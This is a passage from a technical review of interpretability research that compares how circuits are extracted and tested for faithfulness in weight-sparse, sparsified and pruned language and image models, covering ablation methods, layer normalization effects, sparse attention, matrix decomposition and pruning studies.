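In a hypothetical model with four channels, ten nodes each add 1 to the first channel, which favours the right answer. The other three channels carry equally large signals for other purposes, so the values are (10, 10, 10, 10). Their root mean square is 10, and dividing by it gives the first channel a value of 10/10 = 1.

Now suppose we keep only one of the ten nodes and set everything else to zero. The values are (1, 0, 0, 0), with a root mean square of $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$, so the first channel becomes 1/0.5 = 2 after normalization. The circuit has a tenth of the original signal for the right answer, but normalization makes the result twice as strong as in the full model.

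Drori confirmed that signals reaching the last normalization step are smaller in the circuits than in the full models. A natural remedy is to freeze the scale, so that the circuit divides by the same number as the full model. In the example, the single node would then produce a signal of only 1/10 = 0.1, and the circuit would need all ten nodes to reach 1. Freezing the scale did make the circuits in the experiment much larger.

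Freezing the scales did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. Circuits from the model with 3,072 channels did better on same-gender prompts, but circuits from the model with 1,024 channels did worse. Drori found this surprising and suggested that luck might have played a part, because all 100 runs for a given model used the same search settings. Freezing still seems right in principle, but it doesn't fully solve the problem.

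Mean ablation should reduce the rescaling, because removed nodes still contribute their average values and the overall signal shrinks less. But the original method can also strengthen a weak signal after the search, when Gao and colleagues rescale and shift the circuit's output scores to fit the task better. They are unsure whether this step is justified in general.

### The search or the sparse models?

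Drori concludes that the search is flawed, and that the results provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. This seems right, since the tests compare circuits with the models they came from and do not show that sparse models are harder to understand than dense ones. But the main numerical evidence for sparse training is the size of the circuits that this kind of search finds. If faithful circuits are larger, the 16-fold gap in circuit size between sparse and dense models might shrink or grow. Drori therefore suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

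Finding a better measure is hard. Drori tried removing each node from the full model in turn, listing the 20 or so that mattered most, and counting how many were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly, but the missing nodes were often active on nearly every input and had no obvious meaning. They may only keep the model's signals in their normal range, in which case leaving them out of an explanation would do little harm.

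It is also unclear how far the criticism applies to the OpenAI circuits, which came from mean ablation. Drori now suspects that mean ablation would have given more faithful circuits, although the one for the simple pronoun task would then have had about 100 nodes. The bracket circuit has independent support because it correctly predicted two ways to fool the full model, but the average circuits behind the 16-fold figure have no such support.

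Gao and colleagues acknowledged from the start that mean ablation is an imperfect test. They argue that putting a model into an unnatural state should hurt its performance much more often than help it, so the test is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. But the search looks for the rare states that help instead of choosing states at random, and the nonsense task shows that it can find them, at least when it sets removed nodes to zero.

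In the deletion test, the full model fails without the circuit's nodes, which is good evidence that the nodes matter. But a node that matters to the full model can still have a different function there than in the circuit.

Mean ablation has an advantage over activation patching, a common alternative that replaces a node's activation with its value on a paired prompt. In one version of the task about a variable's type, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations between them leaves information about the name unchanged, so the researcher would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. Gao and colleagues found that patching made it easier to get good scores but gave less satisfying circuits.

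### Stricter tests

Gao and colleagues think that only some form of causal scrubbing could give full confidence in a circuit. This test has two conditions:

1. If an explanation treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, swapping one for the other should not affect performance.
2. If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value it takes on ordinary text should not affect performance.

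Mean ablation tests the second condition at only one value of each node, its mean. If a node is +1 on half of tokens and −1 on the rest, its mean is 0, a value it never takes. A circuit might work when the node is fixed at 0 and fail when it is +1 or −1. The OpenAI circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. They meet the first condition on only some tasks, and in early experiments the second condition was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

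The usual test is also weak because it removes all the discarded nodes at once. Suppose one node raises the score of the right answer by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so the search may discard both, even though removing either one alone would change the score. The usual test tries removing only one of the $2^n$ possible subsets of $n$ discarded nodes.

A commenter who works on a related method suggested removing random subsets of the discarded nodes, or letting an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of removal method can matter. They split the weight matrices of a small dense language model into simple pieces, of which about 10,000 are in use, and looked for the ones that make the model continue "The princess lost" with "her".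 The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability of "her" when only the chosen pieces are guaranteed to remain.

| Search method | Pieces kept | Usual ablation | Random ablation | Adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ablation only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial ablation | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit does very well on the usual test. It even gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which is a warning sign, because a faithful copy should not do much better than the original. Random ablation doesn't expose the problem either. A search that used random ablation without an adversary kept 14 pieces, and that circuit also collapsed under adversarial ablation.

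Four of the six pieces carry the association between "princess" and female pronouns, and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The six pieces match the strongest paths in the larger circuit almost exactly and also work for "The lady lost", but they leave out the parts that stop the model from predicting other words. A small circuit may therefore describe the main idea correctly while omitting most of the computation.

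Bushnaq and colleagues also tested a circuit for closing an angle bracket. Removing one group of attention pieces from the full model cut the probability of the right answer from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed the same group from the circuit, the usual ablation method still gave a probability close to 1, which wrongly suggests that the group is unimportant. With adversarial ablation, the probability fell to 0.021, much as it did in the full model.

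An adversary can also be too strong, because it may break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The commenter therefore recommended making it choose the same removals for a whole batch of prompts. Bushnaq and colleagues found that their decomposition of the full model held up fairly well against about 20 steps of adversarial search but not against 160, and they do not think it should be completely resistant. Researchers have to choose the adversary's strength, and a stronger one generally leads to larger circuits. These experiments used a dense model, so we don't know how much the circuits of weight-sparse models would grow under the same test.

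Such problems also arise in dense models. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (2024) identified six ways in which ablation experiments differ and found that scores for well-known circuits were highly sensitive to them. Methods that replace part of a model with an easier-to-read substitute can also mislead. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested one such substitute on a toy model whose workings were known. It found that the substitute could represent a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, which matched the model's behaviour but not its mechanism.

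### Comparing circuits from different models

Even if each circuit were faithful, researchers would still have to choose how to compare them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and weight-sparse models to predict the next step of short logic proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The proof rules are fixed and known, so they could change the method of analysis while keeping the task the same.

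Sheng and Fu first asked whether a dense model and one with 75% weight sparsity use the same attention heads. For each model, they listed the ten heads with the most connections in the circuit, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The average score was 0.666, which corresponds to about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had the same number of connections, and the program broke ties by choosing the heads that came first in its numbering, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the score fell to 0.028, which corresponds to an average of about half a shared head.

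The overlap between groups of connections was also low, at 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline. This matters because OpenAI hopes researchers can use circuits in sparse models to learn what to look for in dense ones. The low overlap doesn't rule that out, since two models can follow the same steps using different components. In one example that Sheng and Fu examined closely, the dense and sparse models followed the same broad sequence of steps but used different components.

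Claims about circuit size can also depend on the method. Sheng and Fu compared models whose early training used proofs that need one rule, proofs that combine several, or a curriculum that moves from the first kind to the second. The curriculum models had the smallest circuits relative to the number of available nodes under one definition of a circuit. Under another, which takes the fewest nodes that keep the loss within a limit, they had the largest circuits at a strict limit of 0.04 and the second largest at limits of 0.08 and above. The OpenAI comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because the sparse model had smaller circuits at every loss the researchers tried.

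Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report their definition of a circuit, loss limit, tie-breaking rule and random baseline, along with other choices that could affect the result. The baseline is important even when a result looks stable. Two extractions from the same sparse model overlapped by about 0.8 in their top groups of connections, but groups chosen at random from those available would have overlapped by about 0.76.

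The study also found some evidence that extracted circuits capture real structure. In a model with 75% weight sparsity, the researchers removed the nodes that appeared in the circuit for a multi-rule proof but not in the circuits for its component rules. Accuracy fell on all five kinds of multi-rule proof, in one case from 97.5% to 29.5% but in another only from 99.5% to 94%. Accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. The circuits had therefore separated the nodes that matter for combining rules from those that matter for applying them. But each removal took out about 3,000 to 20,000 nodes, far too many for a person to trace.

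## Adding sparsity to an already trained language model

Weight-sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing power and produces a new model, whereas the models people most want to audit are dense and already exist. Findings about the new model may not apply to the existing ones, since the circuits of the dense and sparse models that Sheng and Fu trained separately overlapped little. Researchers have therefore tried starting from the dense model. They have trained a sparse partner to match it, retrained the dense model itself to use far fewer attention connections, and rewritten its weight matrices as products of sparse ones.

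### Bridges to a sparse partner

Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model alongside an already trained dense one and connected the two with "bridges", one before every attention block and every MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's residual channels into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. Both are linear maps, except that the encoder also zeroes all but its largest outputs. A bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose dictionary consists of the sparse model's channels.

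The sparse model learns to predict code as usual, while the bridges learn to predict each model's activations from the other's. The training also uses hybrids of the two models. Suppose that the dense model runs as far as block $i$, the encoder $f_i$ converts its activations $h_i^{\text{d}}$, and the sparse model does the rest. The hybrid's predictions should match the dense model's own predictions $y^{\text{d}}$, so the training minimises

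$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{\text{d}},\; S_i(f_i(h_i^{\text{d}}))\big),$$

where $S_i$ is the sparse model from block $i$ onwards and KL measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. A matching term covers hybrids that start sparse and finish dense. Two four-layer models have eight blocks each, which allows $2^8 = 256$ hybrids, but the training uses only those that switch models once.

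The hybrids require the sparse model to do more than copy the dense model's answers, which it could do with completely different computations. The sparse model must also hold the information that the dense model needs, at the same depth and in a form that a linear map can translate.

The researchers can then make a change in the sparse model, where they understand what a channel means, and carry it into the dense one. They first tested this on the string-closing task. This sparse model, too, had a channel whose value depended on which kind of quotation mark had opened the string, and they calculated how much that value would change at each token if the opening mark were single instead of double. The bridge converted this difference into a change to the dense model's activations, which the researchers applied at strengths from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full difference). The dense model's probability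 of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply as the strength increased, even though the prompt still opened it with a double mark.

The second test used code in which `while True` must be followed by a colon and `return True` by a new line. A channel in another sparse partner of the same dense model was strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. The researchers pushed this channel towards its value for `while True` on a prompt ending in `return True`. The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first test. They interpreted this as partly editing the dense model's representation of the line.

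Gao and colleagues call this work preliminary. It covers two hand-picked channels and one four-layer dense model of Python code. The tests show that the dense model has a direction for the kind of quotation mark and that changing it affects the output, but they leave most of the circuit unchecked. Researchers can often find such a direction without a sparse model, by subtracting a dense model's activations on one set of prompts from those on another. To show that the dense model closes strings in the same steps as the sparse model, Gao and colleagues would also have to carry over changes to the other nodes in the circuit and check that each has the predicted effect.

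The dense model loses no accuracy, because its weights don't change. But training a sparse partner to cover everything a leading model can do would take too much compute. Gao and colleagues suggest training one only on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal. They think this could support a safety case, even if it explains little of the model as a whole.

### Cutting attention connections after training

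Modifying the dense model itself takes less compute. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training two existing models with an added penalty for each connection between tokens. The weights remain dense, but the attention pattern becomes sparse. Because this pattern changes with the input, the sparsity is closer to activation sparsity than to weight sparsity.

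In ordinary attention, each token gives at least a little weight to every earlier token. Draye and colleagues add a gate that can completely close the connection between two tokens. For a token with query $q_i$ and an earlier token with key $k_j$, the gate $A_{ij}$ is open with probability $\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The gate is open half the time when $q_i^\top k_j$ is 0, and less than 1% of the time when it is −5.

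The training then looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{l} \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CE} \le \tau,$$

where $\mathbb{E}[|A_l|]$ is the expected number of open gates in layer $l$, CE is the error in predicting the next token, and $\tau$ is the largest error the researchers will accept. The program adjusts the penalty as it goes. While the error is below $\tau$, it pushes harder for sparsity, and when the error rises above $\tau$, it eases off and lets the model recover. An extra term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

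| Model | Connections left open | Error before | Target error | Training time on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 | 7 days |
| OLMo (7 billion parameters) | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.29 | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of the target. An increase of 0.02 means the model gives the correct next token about 2% less probability on average, and 0.04 means about 4% less. This is a small drop for closing more than 99% of the connections, and OLMo kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. The texts were short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. In a preliminary test with an 8,192-token window, a sparse version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model found hidden facts in long texts as reliably as a dense version did.

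To measure the size of circuits, Draye and colleagues patched attention heads one at a time, ranked them by their effect on the answer, and counted how many they needed to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, the dense version needed 61 heads and the sparse version 9. The sparse version's heads also had a cleaner pattern, with each token attending to one earlier token at a fixed distance. On other tasks, such as working out which of two people received a ball, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections.

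The count of heads is more informative than the count of connections, because the dense GPT-2 starts with about 450 times as many open connections. A circuit in the sparse version would therefore have far fewer of them even if it were no better organised. The training does not penalise heads directly, but it leaves some almost entirely inactive. Draye and colleagues also tested their circuits with the usual kind of ablation, which can make a circuit look sufficient when it isn't faithful.

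Sparse attention also makes it easier to trace how features influence each other. Cross-layer transcoders replace a model's MLP blocks with features that are easier to name, but dozens of attention heads may carry the influence of one feature to another. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues found that five heads accounted for 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small" in the sparse model, compared with more than 40 in the dense one. Computing a graph of such influences took minutes instead of hours because closed connections have no influence to calculate. However, the features come from a substitute for the MLP blocks, and Barez and colleagues warn that circuits found this way may cover only part of the model's mechanism.

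### Rewriting weight matrices as sparse products

Sparse attention makes it easier to see which tokens exchange information, but the weight matrices are as dense as before. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work on the matrices directly. They approximate a dense matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. To fit them, they run a little text through the model, record the activations $h$ that reach the matrix, and solve

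$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}_h \|hW - hAB\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|A\|_0 + \|B\|_0 \le K,$$

where $\|A\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries in $A$ and $K$ is the total allowed. Using real activations directs the limited number of entries towards inputs that the model actually meets. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for large matrices, so the program improves $A$ with $B$ fixed, then $B$ with $A$ fixed, and repeats.

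The product creates a new set of units between the matrix's inputs and outputs. Unit $i$ reads from the few inputs with nonzero entries in column $i$ of $A$ and writes to the few outputs with nonzero entries in row $i$ of $B$. Pruning adds no units and leaves only the existing neurons and channels. Suppose that four neurons feed four channels and all 16 weights are 1, so each channel receives the sum of the four neurons. If we prune half the weights evenly, each channel receives the sum of only two neurons. If we instead add one unit that reads all four neurons and writes their sum to all four channels, we reproduce the original exactly with only eight connections. We can also label this single unit "the sum".

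Pruning can only choose among the connections that the dense model already has, which may be partly why ordinary pruning has failed to shrink circuits in image classifiers. The new units only add up signals, so they cannot separate concepts in ways that need a nonlinear step. Their number also never exceeds the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions, whereas an SAE usually has many more features than the layer has channels.

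### How small the decomposed circuits are

Yan and colleagues first replaced an MLP matrix in GPT-2, with 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, with a substitute that had half as many nonzero entries. This raised the model's error by only 0.0009. Their main comparison was with transcoders trained to replace the same matrix. Circuits from the two replacements would be comparable only if both replacements were about equally good, so they required the errors of the two altered models to be within 0.001 of each other. They then ranked the units for each task, kept the best ones, and fixed the rest at their averages.

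At matched error, the decomposition needed substantially fewer connections than the transcoders on all four tasks, whether the researchers measured how much of the task the kept units preserved or how much removing them damaged it. The same pattern held for one matrix in each of several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues also counted the connections needed to complete a phrase such as "from the year 1363 to 13" with a later year. A sparser version of the decomposition, with a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, needed 12,303, and a transcoder needed 184,320. This 15-fold gap somewhat overstates the decomposition's advantage, because the sparser version raised the model's error by 0.0083, compared with 0.0005 for the transcoder. The count also comes from a check that set removed units to zero instead of their averages.

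Part of the advantage comes from how the units are built, since a unit in the matched version has about 1,536 connections on average, while a transcoder feature connected to every input and output has 3,840. Yan and colleagues therefore tested whether the sparsity matters or any set of new units would do. They factorised the same matrix exactly into dense products, one based on random directions. These reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly but needed more connections than the sparse factors, so splitting the matrix is not enough by itself. The dense products were sometimes competitive when the researchers counted units instead of connections.

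The method can be fitted with little text. The matched GPT-2 version used 16,384 tokens, less than 1% of what the transcoders needed. A variant fits the weights alone, without any text, but preserves the model's behaviour less well when the factors are very sparse.

These circuits are small partly because each lies inside a single matrix, while the rest of the model runs unchanged. In the variant fitted without text, three units were enough to keep 96% of the model's score on a task about Python documentation. But the matrix may contribute little to that task, in which case almost any circuit inside it would score well. When Yan and colleagues replaced a whole MLP block instead of one matrix, the results were mixed, and the transcoder was sometimes better.

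The researchers also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 at once, leaving about 32% as many nonzero weights as in the original matrices. The small errors added up, and the model's prediction error reached 3.90. They then trained the nonzero weights on 16.4 million tokens, keeping their positions fixed. This lowered the error to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a weight-sparse model that they trained from scratch on 2.9 billion tokens with almost the same number of nonzero weights. Anyone who already has GPT-2 can therefore reach this error with much less additional training, but the decomposed model also benefits from the text on which GPT-2 was first trained. The weight-sparse model is also much denser than the sparsest ones that Gao and colleagues trained.

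The units are also much harder to read than the components of those models. In the string-closing circuit, four components had 41 connections in total, whereas a single unit here has hundreds. Yan and colleagues labelled six of the units that matter most for the task about years, using the passages that activate them most strongly. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, one to punctuation and one to the names of species. These labels fit the task reasonably well, but they only describe when each unit is active and don't explain how the units work together.

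### Whether the explanation describes the original model

All three methods produce a copy that behaves much like the dense model and is easier to analyse. An auditor needs to know whether an explanation of the copy is also true of the dense model.

Making a trained model's attention sparse often changes which heads and connections matter most. Draye and colleagues expect the model to reorganise and do not try to preserve its original circuits. They compared the most important heads in the dense and sparse versions of GPT-2 and found an overlap of 40% to 50%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many heads they compared. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random sets of 60 would overlap by about 42% on average, but two random sets of 10 would overlap by only 7%. The overlap between individual connections was 5% to 10%, against 2% to 5% for heads paired at random. The sparse version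 therefore keeps some of the dense model's mechanisms, but most of its important connections differ from those in the original.

Draye and colleagues show that a model can do nearly as well with very few connections, and they suggest that much of the computation in attention is redundant. But the model trained for hundreds of thousands of steps while it lost those connections, so it had time to learn other ways to do the same work. The original model may still depend on connections that the sparse one has learned to do without.

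A decomposed matrix stays closer to the original because the method reproduces that matrix's output and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Yan and colleagues caution, however, that a small average error does not guarantee that the two matrices agree on every input, and that different settings could produce different units from the same matrix. The fully decomposed GPT-2 is less closely tied to the original model because its final adjustment trained it to predict text well rather than to match the original.

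A simplified model can agree with the original on average but differ in the cases an auditor cares about. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) tested this with small transformers that had learned to balance brackets or complete code. The researchers simplified the models' internal signals, for example by grouping similar ones together, and compared the results with the originals. The two versions matched well on familiar kinds of input but less well on new kinds, where sometimes only the original was correct and sometimes only the simplified version was. An auditor relying on a simplified version could therefore report a fault that the original doesn't have or miss one that it does.

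The best remedy is to make a prediction from the copy and test it on the original. Bridges are designed for this, since the researchers make the final change in the dense model. Yan and colleagues did something similar when they used the inputs to one of their units to design a small edit to GPT-2's original dense matrix. The edit was meant to strengthen the model's preference for "down" over "left" as the opposite of "up". It increased that preference by 0.216, from a starting value of 3.26, and had very little effect on seven unrelated prompts. An edit based on a random unit had larger side effects for the same gain, but one based directly on the model's activations, with no decomposition, worked better than either. Such tests can confirm that a direction or unit matters in the original, but not that the rest of the explanation is right. Nobody has yet used any of these methods to trace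 a complete circuit in a copy and then verify each step in the dense model.

Developers could avoid the problem by deploying the copy, so that they explain the model people use. Of the models here, the sparse-attention OLMo comes closest to making this practical, because it has 7 billion parameters and predicts text almost as well as the original. But only its attention is sparse. An auditor could more easily see which tokens influence an answer, but the MLP neurons that process each token would still have dense connections.

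## Image classifiers compared before and after pruning

Pruning takes much less compute than training a sparse partner or rewriting a model's matrices, and engineers already do it to save memory. If it also made models easier to explain, auditors would benefit with almost no extra work. Researchers have tested this mainly on image classifiers, by comparing a model before and after pruning. They have found that pruning can split the weights into more separate groups, but there is little evidence that it makes neurons or circuits simpler.

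### Neurons that recognise concepts

In 2019, Frankle and Bau counted how many units in ResNet-50, an image classifier, detect something that a person could name. They trained the network on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes. Their method, network dissection, uses images whose pixels people have labelled with colours, textures, objects and scenes. It marks the areas where a unit responds most strongly, then divides the overlap between the marked area and a concept by the total area the two cover. If the ratio is above 0.05, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

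This is a lenient standard. Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels, dogs cover 200 pixels, and 20 pixels are in both sets. The ratio is 20/280, or about 0.07, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though 80 of its 100 pixels show something else.

Frankle and Bau examined 2,048 units in the last group of layers and repeated the experiment with three networks. The number of detectors stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then gradually fell. Accuracy began to fall at the same point. Detectors for objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than those for simpler things. Even though the networks retrained almost from the start after each round of pruning, the number of detectors never rose.

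The concepts that the detectors recognised changed more than the number of detectors. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the original detectors still recognised some concept, and about 70% of those still recognised the same one. So only a little over half of the original detectors kept their concept. Someone who had labelled the dense model's units could not simply reuse those labels for the pruned model.

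Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, applied a different measure to GoogLeNet, an older image classifier. Their score estimates how well people could predict which new images will activate a unit after seeing examples that activate it strongly and weakly. The score had practically no correlation (0.092) with the share of weights removed.

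They also found that some networks pruned without retraining scored highly even though their accuracy was 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. This can happen because a unit that responds to red things, for example, is easy to predict even if the network does nothing useful with it. Neurons that are easy to describe are therefore not enough to explain how a network reaches its decisions.

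### More modular weights

Pruning might also help by dividing a network into modules that people could study one at a time. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tested this by treating a network as a graph, with neurons as points and the absolute sizes of the weights as the strengths of the links between them. An algorithm divides the neurons into 12 groups $X_1, \dots, X_{12}$, and the researchers calculate

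$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)},$$

where $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the link strengths of every neuron in the group. A lower score means that the groups are more separate. One kind of network scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, so on average about 86% of a group's link strength went to other groups.

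Sparse graphs are easier to divide into separate groups, even if their links are random. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with copies that had the same weights in shuffled positions. In small fully connected networks, pruning 90% of the weights made the groups more separate, often more than in any of 50 shuffled copies. In small convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image, pruned networks were no more modular than their shuffled copies. Larger, unpruned classifiers trained on ImageNet were more modular than their shuffled copies.

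The groups may partly reflect separate computations. Filan and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of images placed side by side. The networks were more modular relative to their shuffled copies when they had to add the two halves' class numbers than when both halves always belonged to the same class. This makes sense if the network processes each half separately before adding.

Even so, the modules are far from self-contained. An earlier paper on the same method, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes the trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The measure also uses only the weights, so it can't show whether different modules respond to different things.

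### Attribution maps after light and heavy pruning

The most favourable results for pruning come from attribution maps. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned ResNet-18 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. After each round of pruning, they reset the remaining weights to their starting values and retrained the network. Accuracy was 84.2% before pruning, 85.6% with 30% of the weights removed and 84.0% with 70% removed.

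The researchers made the maps in two ways. Vanilla gradients score each pixel by how much a tiny change to it would change the output. Integrated gradients add up these effects along a path from a blank image to the real one. To test a map's faithfulness, the researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how quickly accuracy fell. It should fall quickly if those are the pixels that matter.

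Pruning concentrated both kinds of map on fewer pixels, and most of this change had occurred by 10% to 20% pruning. Vanilla gradients were most faithful at 20%. Integrated gradients didn't become more faithful until more than 30% of the weights were removed, and they were most faithful at 50% to 70%.

Suwal and colleagues also extracted the main visual concepts behind the "parachute" class. In the dense model, these were mostly bright canopies against clear skies. Light pruning preserved them, but at 30% pruning and above they became mixed with water, fabric folds and unrelated textures. At 70%, most were mixed or irrelevant, although accuracy had barely changed.

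The researchers conclude that moderate pruning improves explanations but heavy pruning makes them worse. However, the concepts began to deteriorate at about the point where integrated gradients began to improve, so the best amount of pruning depends on which kind of explanation one wants. The evidence about concepts is weak because it comes from looking at pictures for a single class.

The best amount of pruning also depends on the model. In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) looked for "sweet spots", sparsity levels at which both accuracy and attribution maps improve. They found one at 15% sparsity in ResNet-18 and one at 25.8% in ResNet-50. They also tested two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. One had only a partial sweet spot and the other had none.

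Cassano and colleagues scored each map by how much of it fell on the object in the photo, which does not measure faithfulness. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water and would score low. In the convolutional networks, these scores held steady or rose as accuracy fell, so a map can look more sensible while the model gets worse.

### Why recovery finetuning confounds the comparison

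Most of these studies compare a dense model with one that the researchers pruned and trained further, so any difference could come from the missing weights or the extra training. Von Rad and Seuffert trained a dense GoogLeNet for 50 more rounds, but they used it to check whether extra training explained the pruned models' accuracy, not their interpretability scores. Suwal and colleagues don't report resetting and retraining a dense model in the same way as the pruned ones.

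In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights of DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, using Wanda or magnitude pruning. Zhang then trained the pruned models for two more passes through the data, some on the correct labels and others to copy the dense model's predictions (distillation). Zhang also added the missing control, a separate dense model given the same label training without any pruning.

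Accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.6% after Zhang removed half the original model's weights with Wanda and retrained it on labels. The dense control, which was retrained without pruning, also fell to 81.6%, so it would be misleading to attribute the loss to pruning by comparing the pruned model only with the original. Retraining also made the dense model more confident, raising the average probability of its chosen class from 0.78 to 0.89, which affects any measure based on those probabilities.

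Retraining made neurons less specific to a class, and pruning partly reversed the drop. For each class, Zhang took the 50 most important neurons in the last block and measured how well their activations separate images of that class from other images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The dense model scored 0.853, the retrained dense control scored 0.773, and the model at 70% sparsity scored 0.791. This measure is also misleading without the control, because the drop from 0.853 to 0.791 would seem to come from pruning.

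Zhang compared the models at five levels of explanation. The pruned models in the table come from Wanda followed by training on labels.

| Level | Measure | Simpler or better if | Dense | Dense, retrained | 70% sparse | 90% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Modularity gap | higher | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Neurons | Separation of classes | higher | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
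| SAE features | Separation of classes | higher | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | not tested |
| Class circuits | Share of all nodes | lower | 15.0% | about 0.24 points above dense | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Attribution maps | Advantage over random maps | higher | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Retraining had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70% in 10 of 14 comparisons across the measures for neurons, SAE features and attribution maps. Some effects of pruning reversed in DeiT-B, the second model Zhang tested, where pruning made the neurons slightly less specific than retraining alone did.

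The results for SAE features are the least certain. Between 68% and 86% of the features in these SAEs never became active, and the SAEs reconstructed the pruned models' activations less accurately. Any measured difference between two models may therefore be partly due to their SAEs.

### Simpler weights without simpler circuits

Pruning made only the weights clearly simpler. The modularity gap is the average n-cut of shuffled copies of the network minus the n-cut of the real network, so a larger gap means more modular weights. Pruning doubled the gap at 70% sparsity and almost quadrupled it at 90%, while retraining alone did not change it.

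Most of the increase comes from the positions of the zeros. When Zhang kept the zeros in place and shuffled only the remaining weights, the gap at 70% sparsity was 0.33 instead of 0.54, not far above the dense model's 0.27. Wanda removed connections in a pattern that makes the graph easier to divide into groups, but this doesn't show that the groups have different functions.

Zhang therefore looked for class circuits, sets of nodes that reproduce the model's decision about whether an image belongs to a particular class. A node is one of 74,160 activations across the model's 12 blocks, such as an MLP neuron or the output of one attention head's query. The search method is similar to that of Gao and colleagues and also uses mean ablation.

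Three changes make the circuits of different models easier to compare. The first is to train each circuit to match its own model's decisions, including the mistakes. When Zhang instead trained circuits on the correct labels, those from a 90%-sparse model separated their class from others with 90.4% accuracy, while the model itself reached only 82.6%, a clear sign that the circuits were unfaithful to the model.

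The second change deals with layer normalization, which can amplify the few signals left in a circuit. If the full model divides its signals by $s_{\text{clean}}$ and the circuit would normally divide by $s$, Zhang's circuit divides by

$$\max(s_{\text{clean}}, s).$$

The circuit can therefore shrink a signal more than the full model does, but never magnify it more. Fixing the scale at exactly $s_{\text{clean}}$ made training unstable, and nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes.

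The third change is to compare circuits that match their models equally well. Simple agreement is a poor measure of this. Suppose that a heavily pruned model recognises the class in only 20 of 100 test images. A circuit that always answers "no" agrees with it 80% of the time without having learned anything. Zhang used Cohen's kappa instead,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In this example both are 0.8, so $\kappa$ is 0. For each class, Zhang found the lowest $\kappa$ that any model's circuit reached and trimmed the other models' circuits until they reached the same value. For the American alligator class, this reduced the dense circuit from 16.7% to 15.8% of the nodes.

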